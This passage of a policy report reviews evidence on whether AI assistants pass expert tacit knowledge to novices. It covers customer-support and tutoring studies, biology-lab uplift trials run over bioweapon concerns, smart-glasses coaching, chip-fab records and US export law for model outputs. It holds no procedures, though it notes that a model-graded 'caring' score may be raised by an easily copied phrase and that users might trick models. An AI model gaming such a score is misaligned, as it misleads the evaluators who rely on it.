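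The tool ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The tool's developer trained the model further on past chats, labelled by whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. The tool then followed live chats and suggested replies or links to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

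The company had few trainers and a limited budget, so agents received the tool at different times, mostly between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. This allowed the researchers to compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet, using the equation

problems solved per hour = agent + month + experience + β × tool

The first three terms account for differences between agents, busy or quiet months, and time in the job. The last term is 1 if the agent has the tool and 0 if not, so β is the tool's effect. The estimated effect was 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% gain over the earlier average of 1.97.

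Gains varied widely around the average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, and the lowest fifth by earlier performance improved by 36%. The best fifth did not gain significantly, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower customer ratings. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

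This pattern would be expected if the tool was passing on the habits of the best agents, who had nothing to learn from themselves. Two further results support that explanation. When the software failed, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than before they had it. This gain grew with months of use, and it appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely but not among those who had often ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the strongest and weakest agents wrote more alike once they had the tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of their writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61, while an agent's own chats from one month to the next typically scored 0.67.

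Neither result is conclusive. Failures were rare, so the estimates are noisy. The researchers call the comparison of writing "only suggestive" because customers may have asked about different things. Some of the gain also had little to do with expert judgement, since the tool improved the agents' English and saved them from searching for documents.

The tool shortened chats most for moderately rare problems, by about 14%, compared with 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems, and the tool had too few examples of some rare ones to make any suggestion. A later model might reason its way to an answer without examples, which GPT-3 could seldom do.

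The company's product was also fairly stable, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that such a tool might spread outdated practice in a fast-changing field. They also worry that the best agents may have contributed fewer new solutions for later versions of the tool to learn from, because these agents followed more of its suggestions over time.

### Maths tutors who did better than their own explanations

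In the tutoring experiment mentioned earlier, Cho and colleagues had a model write out the rules, which in the support study had stayed inside the model. They used an existing collection of 700 short chats between tutors and primary-school pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The collection's creators had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve.

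Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract the experts' thinking from 320 of the chats, and it produced eight steps. The team then recruited 500 people online in the United States who had never tutored maths. Each received either one version of the guidance or none, and all saw three worked examples before replying to five pupils' mistakes. The team excluded those who didn't follow the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the team calculated how far the novices fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

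| Guidance for novices | Average shortfall against experts (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account, from interviews | 0.43 |
| Model's account, without seeing any chats | 0.48 |
| Model's account from 320 chats, held to three steps | 0.46 |
| Model's account from 320 chats, any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the last version scored about half a point better than those with the experts' own account, a statistically significant difference. Novices with the last version also scored slightly above the experts, which is why the figure is negative, but the margin of error runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the study does not establish that they were as good as the experts.

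About four-fifths of the advantage over the experts' own account came from the caring score, which differed by 0.82 points. The two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. The model's second step was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, while the interview version listed encouragement as one of about ten strategies. The experts may have considered it too obvious to stress, much as the laser builders never mentioned where they put the capacitor. But opening with "good try" is also easy to copy and will raise a score for caring.

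The scoring is a weakness, since GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and marked the results. The team checked GPT-4o's scoring against that of eight experienced tutors on a sample of 40 replies. The rankings agreed fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54), which matters more for engineering. Scoring with a model from a different company, xAI's Grok, gave similar results.

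Three further tests concern what the method requires. In these, the guidance went to a language model, which wrote the replies itself.

- **Number of records.** One to three chats gave unstable results. Quality rose as the team added more, then levelled off.
- **Strength of the model.** Guidance extracted by Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, did not help at all, whereas two stronger Claude models from 2025 largely reproduced the main result.
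- **Knowledge of the subject.** General tutoring tips from a college website did about as well overall as guidance from the chats, but scored 0.4 points lower on usefulness, and tips from another university scored 0.6 lower.

The experiment covered one subject, lasted a short time and did not measure whether pupils learned more. Its conditions also favoured the method, because an expert tutor and the model both see only a few lines of chat when replying to a written mistake.

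### A student with a faulty circuit

Written descriptions of hardware rarely include everything that matters. In the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Ash and Hu (2026) followed one fourth-year electrical engineering student who used GPT-4o on his own projects. Their study bears on how well a model can diagnose a fault from someone's description alone, a different part of the problem from training on expert records, which they did not do.

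The student fixed software faults quickly by pasting in the error message, and the suggested correction usually worked the first time. In a second session he tried to connect a small computer board to another chip. GPT-4o at first treated the problem as a software fault, then listed other possible causes, starting with the easiest to check. After ten messages and an hour he gave up, because he had no spare cable or second computer to test the remaining causes.

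The student found the information about components accurate and said the model made him more confident. But he had to describe the circuit in small pieces, because otherwise GPT-4o might assign several components to the same pins. In long sessions it would "start to forget things" about the wiring until he corrected it. The study had one student, no comparison group and an old model, so it cannot be used to estimate uplift. Newer models keep track of long conversations much better, but someone would still have had to swap the cable.

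A chipmaking machine produces far more data about its own condition than a student's circuit does, so a model connected to its sensors would have more information to start with. The model would still need people to carry out any test that the machine cannot run on itself.

### Who holds the records of chip machines

None of these studies took place in a fab, so their implications for technology controls are inferred. The support company owned every chat by its best agents, but many of the best experts on chip machines work for the vendor, and the vendor and its customers each hold only some of the records of those experts' work.

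SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* (2026), an article from the chip industry's trade association, lists process recipes, measurement settings, machine readings, records of engineering changes and yield models among the data a fab holds. It also warns that fabs often have limited visibility into what vendors do when they maintain equipment. The article raises this as a security concern, but it also means that a fab may lack a record of the expert work it would most like to learn from. The table gives a likely division of records between fabs and vendors.

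| Record | Fab | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and their past versions | Complete | Its own starting recipes |
| Wafer measurements and yield | Complete | Only what customers share |
| Machine readings | Those the machine passes on | More detailed, where customers allow access |
| Repairs by the fab's own staff | Complete, if staff wrote them down | Few |
| Repairs by vendor engineers | Dates, parts and perhaps a short report | Full service reports |
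| Faults at other fabs | Almost none | Many |

Vendors do not see every stoppage either. Di Iorio, speaking for the toolmaker Revasum in *Equipment Performance Data Sharing and IP Concerns, An OEM Perspective*, argues that a vendor needs to know about all of them, including those its field engineers never attend. A fab's records of routine faults may therefore be better than the vendor's. But Di Iorio explains that a vendor can remove customers' details from the reports and build a shared base of known problems, which no single customer could do.

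Large vendors already use their position in this way. Applied Materials has told investors that it uses data from its installed machines to improve results for customers who subscribe to its services. Futurum Group's *Applied Materials Q3 FY 2026* reports more than 37,000 connected chambers, the sealed compartments in which machines process wafers. ASML's support engineers use AI in the field to help diagnose machines, according to the company's *Annual Report 2025*. For now, vendors are best placed to learn from their own engineers' records, and a fab under a servicing ban does not benefit.

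The records a fab does hold may lack the detail a model needs to learn from them. *Plant Memory* (2026), which deals with rice-processing equipment, notes that a typical maintenance system lists the parts used and their cost but rarely why the machine failed or what fixed it. Chip fabs probably keep better notes. But an entry that reads only "replaced valve" leaves out the checks that led the engineer to the valve, and those checks are the judgement a model would need to learn.

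The machines may have recorded more than people wrote down. If a fab kept complete logs from before and after a vendor engineer's visit, a model could compare them and list every setting that changed. With enough visits, it might infer which symptoms led to which changes. But many older logs survive only as samples or summaries. Vendor visits for American machines at advanced Chinese fabs also largely stopped in October 2022, so the records cover those machines when they were younger and may not include the faults that come with age.

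Fabs can also create new records. The managers of the Shenzhen EUV project filmed every desk where graduates took components apart, and that footage is the kind of material this method needs. A former vendor engineer hired by a fab could produce similar records of repairs on machines they know.

Another option is to question the staff who once worked beside vendor engineers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that questions one employee after another to fill gaps in a document. It succeeded in 94.9% of its attempts, but other language models played the employees, and all their knowledge was already written down as facts about a data table. The test is therefore weak evidence that the agent could draw out knowledge people struggle to express.

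### Learning from the fab's own machines

A company's own records can be enough to build an assistant if it also has its own experts. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answered 10,664 questions over eight months on a production line at Bosch, the German engineering company. The assistant breaks a question into parts, such as the station, the symptom and the error code, and compares them with past maintenance events, weighting each part as Bosch's experts advised. It then writes an answer from the closest matches.

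In a trial, the assistant ranked the right record first 96.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for an ordinary text search. On the live line, experts confirmed errors in 3.75% of its answers, though some errors may have gone unreported. But the line does not make chips, and the assistant mostly retrieves what senior engineers had already written down, so it has less to retrieve at a fab whose best experts worked for the vendor.

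A fab could also do without expert records and learn from results, by changing a setting and seeing whether the wafers improve. Whether this is practical depends on where it measures. Take the badly tuned 500-step fab described earlier, and suppose its engineers bring one step up to the standard of the well-tuned fab. That step's fatal defects fall from five per seven wafers to one per seven. If defects occur at random, the number of wafers needed under each setting to distinguish the improvement from chance is roughly

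n = 4 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the average numbers of defects counted per wafer before and after the change, and the factor of 4 comes from requiring the difference to be twice its standard deviation. If the fab inspects wafers just before and just after the step, it counts only that step's defects, and n is about 11. If it waits for finished wafers, each carries around 350 defects from all the other steps, and n is nearly 9,000. Results would also arrive weeks or months later.

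Feedback can therefore replace much expert tuning as long as the fab can inspect wafers between steps. That makes the inspection machines especially important, and KLA, which supplied many of them, was among the vendors that withdrew.

Feedback is much less useful for rare faults, because a fab cannot learn from a failure it has not yet had. Fabs could pool their data instead. In *Artificial Intelligence with Open and Scaled Data Sharing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bom, Davis and colleagues describe an American project in which chip-industry manufacturers, some of them competitors, agreed on a way to share data. The main result, given in the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *AI with Open and Scaled Data Sharing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, was that a model trained on data from five etching machines at different sites was 30% to 50% better at predicting whether a wafer would be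 flat enough than models trained on one machine each.

Predicting flatness from 100,000 routine batches is very different from diagnosing a fault that hardly ever happens. Ten fabs with ten machines each would collect about one example a year of the once-in-a-century fault described earlier, a tenth of what the vendor sees. Pooled records would also include little from the most advanced fabs outside China, where faults in the newest machines first appear.

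## 2024 to 2026: Trials of AI help for novices in laboratories

Even if a model has absorbed expert judgement, people may not be able to use it, because they have to ask for it, understand the answer and carry it out. Researchers can test these steps together by giving some people an AI assistant and others only the usual sources, then comparing what each group manages to make. The main randomised evidence comes from biology trials with beginners.

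The first trials were in biology because of fears about biological weapons. Lack of skill may be the main barrier to making them, so AI developers and governments want to know whether an AI assistant lowers that barrier.

Biology also suits trials for practical reasons. Researchers can choose a harmless procedure that needs skills similar to those for a dangerous one, beginners can take part after safety training, and researchers can use an instrument to check within days or weeks whether an attempt worked. A similar trial in a fab would tie up machines that cost millions of dollars each, and the owner would have little reason to publish the result.

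RAND (a policy research organisation) and OpenAI published the first studies in 2024. Participants in both wrote plans and answers but did no laboratory work, and neither study found a statistically significant advantage for those with a language model. By early 2025 written tests had become less informative because models were beating the experts. Luca Righetti of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unknown whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work.

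### Ten people at Los Alamos

For the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Each person had to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. The task took three days, each day's work depended on the previous day's, and people who failed could start again once.

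| Outcome | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and o1 (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Finished, and an instrument detected the product | 2 | 3 |

The o1 group did better on every measure, but the trial was too small to show that o1 was the reason. Four of the ten people finished at the first attempt. If o1 made no difference, at least three of those four would still be in the o1 group 26% of the time. For success within two attempts, the equivalent figure is 50%. Even if all five people with o1 had finished and only two of the others had, the figure would be 8%, above the usual 5% threshold. Specialists also gave brief guidance to people who were stuck, so the completion rates probably overstate what beginners could do alone.

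In early rehearsals for a small study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. It was probably describing a typical laboratory machine rather than the one on the bench. The final setup used o1 with a research mode, which seemed to solve this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should describe in detail how people use the assistant, and should not aim for statistical significance. That advice suits a developer looking for faults in a product better than a government that wants to know how large the effect is. The researchers also suggest that the size of the AI group should be roughly one divided by the chance that the person of concern would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group would need about 100 people.

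### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran a trial fifteen times as large. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, with all known chatbots blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen biological questions. Nobody in either group could write to another person for help.

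Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The team registered the main outcome in advance, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task.

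| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

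The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells (P = 0.059), where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). This is some evidence that AI helped, but it is weaker than the P value suggests, because the team made many comparisons and one may well look significant by chance.

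The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI at the success rates that occurred. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people in the AI group and two fewer in the internet group had finished, the rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and the headline result would have been that AI doubled success.

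Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which in simplified form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = person + task + AI effect on that task

Here p is the probability that a given person completes a given task. The first two terms account for differences in people's ability and in task difficulty, and the last is zero for anyone without AI. The model assumes that the AI effects on the five tasks are related but not identical, so tasks that many people completed help to estimate the effect on tasks that few did. For a typical task of this kind, AI multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), and the estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The team chose this analysis after the fact, so it supports running a larger trial but cannot replace one.

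They also divided the four longer tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the last step of assembling DNA. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. A second model accounts for this by using only the furthest step each person reached in each task. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

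The internet group's results are equally relevant to tacit knowledge. Biologists usually learn from an experienced colleague how to keep cells uncontaminated and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Yet 55% of the beginners without AI managed to do this, far more than the team had expected. In Collins's study of the 1970s laser, by contrast, nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone. Video probably accounts for part of the difference, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Video shows movements that text leaves out, and everyone had access to it, so an assistant had less to add.

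The results surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, forecast 8% and 16%. Experts in a skill may find it hard to judge how beginners will do, although with so few virologists the difference could be chance. If someone repeated the trial, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

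### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

The trial's chat records cast doubt on many readers' conclusion that beginners can get good advice from a model but lack the manual skill to follow it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND reexamined the records, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes their findings from the DNA task.

Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a way to join them, a computational task that a model should be good at. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right pieces. Only 12 then produced the correct result, so hand skill appeared to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. According to participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces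 in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

Without the bad advice, about 32% of the AI group might have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 would have made the right choices and that 41% of them would then have succeeded, which gives about 25 of the group's 77 people. It is likely too high, because those who did choose correctly were probably more able, and the others might have done worse at the bench. Even on this estimate, 59% of the beginners who received good advice would have failed.

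Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. Their analysis suggests that part of the failure came from plain errors rather than missing tacit knowledge. Better models will mostly correct such errors but may never supply the tacit knowledge.

### Answering well and doing well

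In February 2026, the same month as the Active Site paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave a very different impression. The researchers, most of them from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, all done on a computer. Some problems were multiple-choice, others required programming, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

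Novices with AI had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for those with the internet alone, an increase of roughly three and a half times. The headline claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate used a ratio of odds. The improvement was still far larger than any in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

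Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49%, novices with AI 25% and experts 33%. Participants lost good information when they asked poor questions, rejected sound answers or could not choose between models that disagreed. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

AI showed no benefit on one long design exercise, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. The result is uncertain because some models refused to help with the exercise and the team accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it fits the general point that how much AI helps depends on what the control group already has.

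Laboratory work adds further places to fail, because someone has to carry out each answer, notice when the result is wrong and work out which step caused it. If a procedure involves ten decisions and a single wrong one ruins the result, a person who gets each decision right 90% of the time will succeed about 35% of the time. Raising that accuracy to 95% raises the success rate to about 60%. So a model with excellent scores can lead to few successes at the bench, and a modest improvement in the model can lead to many more. Repeated attempts help only people who can tell what went wrong.

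Trained scientists seem to face a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory archives, gave AI agents the records that existed at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well, but one-sentence hints showed that they often failed to apply relevant knowledge they already had.

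The evidence in daily lab work is also messier than in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026 and explained that earlier tests used images and charts selected for publication, whereas daily work includes failed experiments and ambiguous pictures.

There are signs of larger gains when skilled people do the bench work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. This figure is relative to the starting procedure, not to what the same scientists would have achieved without GPT-5, so it is not an uplift in the sense used here. The result does show that a model can suggest improvements an expert had not already made.

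### Whether novices were the right people to test

The most serious criticism of the Active Site trial is that it tested novices, whereas states, companies and most of the groups that have tried to make biological weapons employed trained people. Trained people usually have specific gaps, such as one technique they have never used, and a model can fill such a gap more easily than it can replace an education. They can also ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. If this is right, better models will help experts long before they help beginners, and a government that waits for a trial of novices to show an effect will find out late.

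Defenders of novice trials argue that, for weapons, untrained people far outnumber trained ones, so a small risk from each may add up to a larger total. This argument is weak for technology controls, where the users are a few firms that hire engineers.

The other reply is practical. Novices resemble one another enough to compare in groups, while a researcher with three years' experience and one with twenty are both experts and have little else in common. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a matched task without it, so that everyone serves as their own comparison. Let B be the variance between people and W the variance between one person's own results on similar tasks. With N people in total, the variance of the estimated AI effect is

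two separate groups: 4 × (B + W) / N

crossover: 2 × W / N

If experts differ greatly, with B nine times W, a crossover with 20 people is as precise as a trial that splits 400 people into two groups. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this design for their ten participants without a science background, who alternated between having AI and not having it. The drawback is that people remember what they learned, so an engineer who solves the first fault with an assistant may do better on the second, even without it. This makes the assistant look less useful than it was. Varying the order of the conditions reduces this problem but does not remove it.

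Righetti, a senior author of the trial, agrees that experts need studying. He argues in his post for METR that researchers should start testing such designs now, because teams of experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in work that nobody has done before. Active Site also thinks it could extend its method to doctoral students and to other skills, such as chemical synthesis.

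Another criticism is that the models are out of date. Participants used models from mid-2025, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore argues for running large trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can apply to every model. He considers setup time a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major set of test questions, but took four people more than a year to set up. Older results need careful reading because errors in choosing DNA have already become rarer, while beginners' lack of manual skill has not changed since 2025.

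Critics also say that the participants barely knew how to use the tools. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture is often the quickest way to describe a failed experiment. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more or uploaded more images did not succeed more often, but this is weak evidence against the critics, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Righetti thinks the trial measured the model and the user together, and that it may understate what the same model could do for people with more practice and better software. He adds that nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind underestimate or overestimate how much AI helps.

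### Coaching through a camera

A system that watches the work might lose less information than one that relies on typed questions. A group from Stanford and Princeton developed LabOS, which uses smart glasses to send video of the wearer's hands to a model. Every 5 to 10 seconds the model compares the video with the written procedure, and the glasses display the next step or a warning. The user does not have to know what to ask, which was one of the difficulties in the Active Site trial.

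General models were poor at interpreting videos of laboratory work. For *LabOS* (2025), Cong, Zhang and colleagues filmed seven researchers doing real experiments in more than 200 sessions, and asked models to describe the steps and find the mistakes. The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 out of 5 for describing the steps, and the leading models scored about 2 for finding the mistakes. The team then trained an open model on laboratory videos, and its largest version detected more than 90% of errors in videos it had not seen. Those test videos came from the same collections as the training videos, so the system may do less well in an unfamiliar laboratory.

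LabOS can also record an experienced researcher at work and use the recording to coach a beginner. In Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, Le Cong, one of the group's leaders, says that junior scientists with a week of LabOS training matched experts on one procedure so closely that "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor". Cong both built the system and judged the results, and a week of any training would have helped the junior scientists. Kourosh Darvish of the University of Toronto, who was not involved, called the work promising but stressed the need for shared standards to evaluate it. Stanford lists the technology as a laboratory prototype.

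Scientists describe a more modest use. One quoted in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted the camera to keep track of things she would normally watch but could not while concentrating on a problem. Another idea was an alarm that sounds when someone leaves an incubator door open in an empty room. Such a system would prevent lapses by people who already have the skill.

The evidence closest to chipmaking comes from a cleanroom at Harvard, where researchers make small devices using some of the same kinds of process as a fab. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, a system built around a headset. Its developers first recorded experts at work, including their gaze and hand movements, and matched the recordings to the steps of each procedure. One part of the system describes what the headset's camera sees,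 another works out which step the user has reached, and a third compares the user's actions with the procedure and gives advice.

Beginners tried etching a wafer, coating one with a thin film and printing a pattern. Those who had only the operating manual often failed to finish or did steps in the wrong order. With APEX, they completed the etching procedure as productively as a typical experienced user, and their first coating was within the target thickness. The system also detected four serious etching mistakes, such as opening the chamber too early, with an average accuracy of 96%. This monitoring could also help experienced users, who sometimes confuse settings when they run several projects at once.

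The comparison favours APEX because people in a real laboratory have more than a manual. The Active Site control group could use the whole internet, including video, and a new cleanroom user can normally ask a colleague. APEX also had recordings of experts using the same machines as the beginners, and a fab can make such recordings only while it still has someone who knows the machine.

### What carries over to a chip fab

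Unlike the trial participants, engineers in a fab know what their machines should do, so they can spot an impossible instruction, describe a fault precisely and give hints like those that improved the agents' choices in LabBench. Much of what went wrong in the Active Site trial would therefore matter less. But an assistant would also have to be better to improve on what these engineers can already do.

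Molecular biologists publish their methods in great detail, yet models from 2025 still gave wrong advice about those methods. Toolmakers publish far less, so a model depends more on the fab's own documents, which the engineers also have. Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit of AI disappeared when both groups started with the key paper, so the better a fab's records, the more an assistant's benefit has to come from reasoning and speed.

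The results on hand skill carry over least. APEX taught people to load wafers and set machines, which modern fabs have mostly automated, and none of these trials tested the maintenance and repair that people still do by hand. Beginners did well with video and camera coaching, which suggests that such coaching might also help with maintenance and repair if someone has filmed that work.

A modest effect would also be worth more in a fab than in the trial. Active Site counted only full success because an almost complete virus is of no use, and a 1.4-fold improvement on a 5% chance of success means most people still fail. But a fab can sell every chip that works. In the badly tuned fab described earlier, the same improvement would raise the yield on large chips from about 5% to about 7%. Under the simple yield formula, engineers could achieve that by cutting defects by only 11%. No trial has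 shown that an assistant can do this, but the Active Site result is not evidence against it, since an effect of that size lies well within the trial's margin of error.

Eight weeks is also short compared with the time a fab has. Controls on know-how mostly cause delay, so the important measure is often how much sooner a fab's engineers solve a problem with AI. The clearest gain in the Active Site trial was in speed, with people using AI growing cells about six days earlier than people without it. A trial with fab engineers should therefore record how long each diagnosis or repair takes, as well as whether it succeeds.

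## 2025 to 2026: Whether a model's answer counts as an export

An American company that runs an AI assistant may need a licence before letting it help a restricted fab repair a machine. This depends on definitions that officials wrote for drawings, manuals and conversations between engineers. In December 2025 an American legal group argued that these definitions already cover text written by a model. Six months later the US Commerce Department used export law to cut foreigners off from two AI models, though it was worried about hacking rather than chipmaking.

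### What the rules control, and who counts as foreign

The United States has two main sets of export rules, and both control information as well as objects. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs, cover commercial goods that also have military uses, including chipmaking machines. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military equipment.

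The Commerce rules call controlled information "technology". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the statute's definition, information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, and notes that the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". The ITAR term is "technical data", which means information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a military article. ITAR is stricter. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, it requires government authorisation for virtually any export of technical data to a foreigner, whereas the Commerce rules have various exceptions for allied countries.

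"Required" has a narrow meaning under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the agreement among about forty countries that shapes most national control lists. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, controls on technology are tied to a particular listed item and apply only to information that lets the item reach or exceed the performance that put it on the list. If a list covers etching machines above a certain precision, the design of the component that gives the machine its precision would qualify, but instructions for tightening a bolt on the housing would not if the same bolt holds the housing of an ordinary machine. The Wassenaar definition covers technical assistance as well as technical data, so it includes a person's help as well as blueprints and manuals.

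The October 2022 rule goes further, because it covers American technical information bound for an advanced Chinese fab even if no list mentions it. For such a fab, the rule might cover information about the bolt.

Anyone who releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer at a Californian toolmaker explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. If the colleague was born in China but later became a Canadian citizen, it is an export to Canada. If the colleague has a green card, it is not an export, because US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

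Both sets of rules exclude information that anyone can read, since controlling it would be futile and would burden research. The Commerce rules exclude "published" information, meaning anything open to the public with no restriction on passing it on, such as the text of an ordinary website. ITAR excludes information in the "public domain", which depends on particular channels such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that scientists ordinarily publish. A fact on a website can therefore be uncontrolled under the Commerce rules but controlled under ITAR. A toolmaker's confidential service manual qualifies for neither exclusion, even if many customers have a copy.

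### The Law Reform Institute's argument

The Law Reform Institute, a legal research group, argued in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that the rules can cover a model's answers without Congress or the agencies changing any definition. It reasoned that neither definition of controlled information mentions an author, so a missile schematic is technical data whether an engineer drew it, a clerk photocopied it or a model generated it, and it does the same harm in each case.

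The Institute accepts that the published-information exclusions cover many answers, because developers train models largely on public text and many answers only repeat it. But a model can also combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce information that no source contains. Some training text may never have met the legal test for publication, particularly under ITAR. And an answer to one user is a private message, so it does not count as published merely because the chatbot is open to everyone.

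It is unclear how far the argument about combination extends. Engineers routinely combine public facts, and a rule that made each combination a controlled item would cover much ordinary consulting. The argument is stronger for a long answer that settles a design than for a paragraph that summarises three papers. A regulator would have to draw a line between the two, and neither Commerce nor the State Department had done so when the Institute wrote.

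There must also be an exporter, who bears the liability. The Commerce rules define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" sending the item. When a user in China asks an American model a question, the user is the recipient. The Institute concludes that the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access to it, at least where one company does both. It leaves aside open-weight models, which users run themselves.

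The developer's system supplies information, so the developer is unlike a telephone company, which only carries what a caller already has and does not export a drawing when an engineer describes it over the line. A harder problem is that the developer, unlike an ordinary exporter, does not know what it is sending. That ignorance may not protect it under the Commerce rules, since civil penalties apply without proof of fault, and the Institute thinks a developer could be liable even for an answer that a user obtained by tricking the model.

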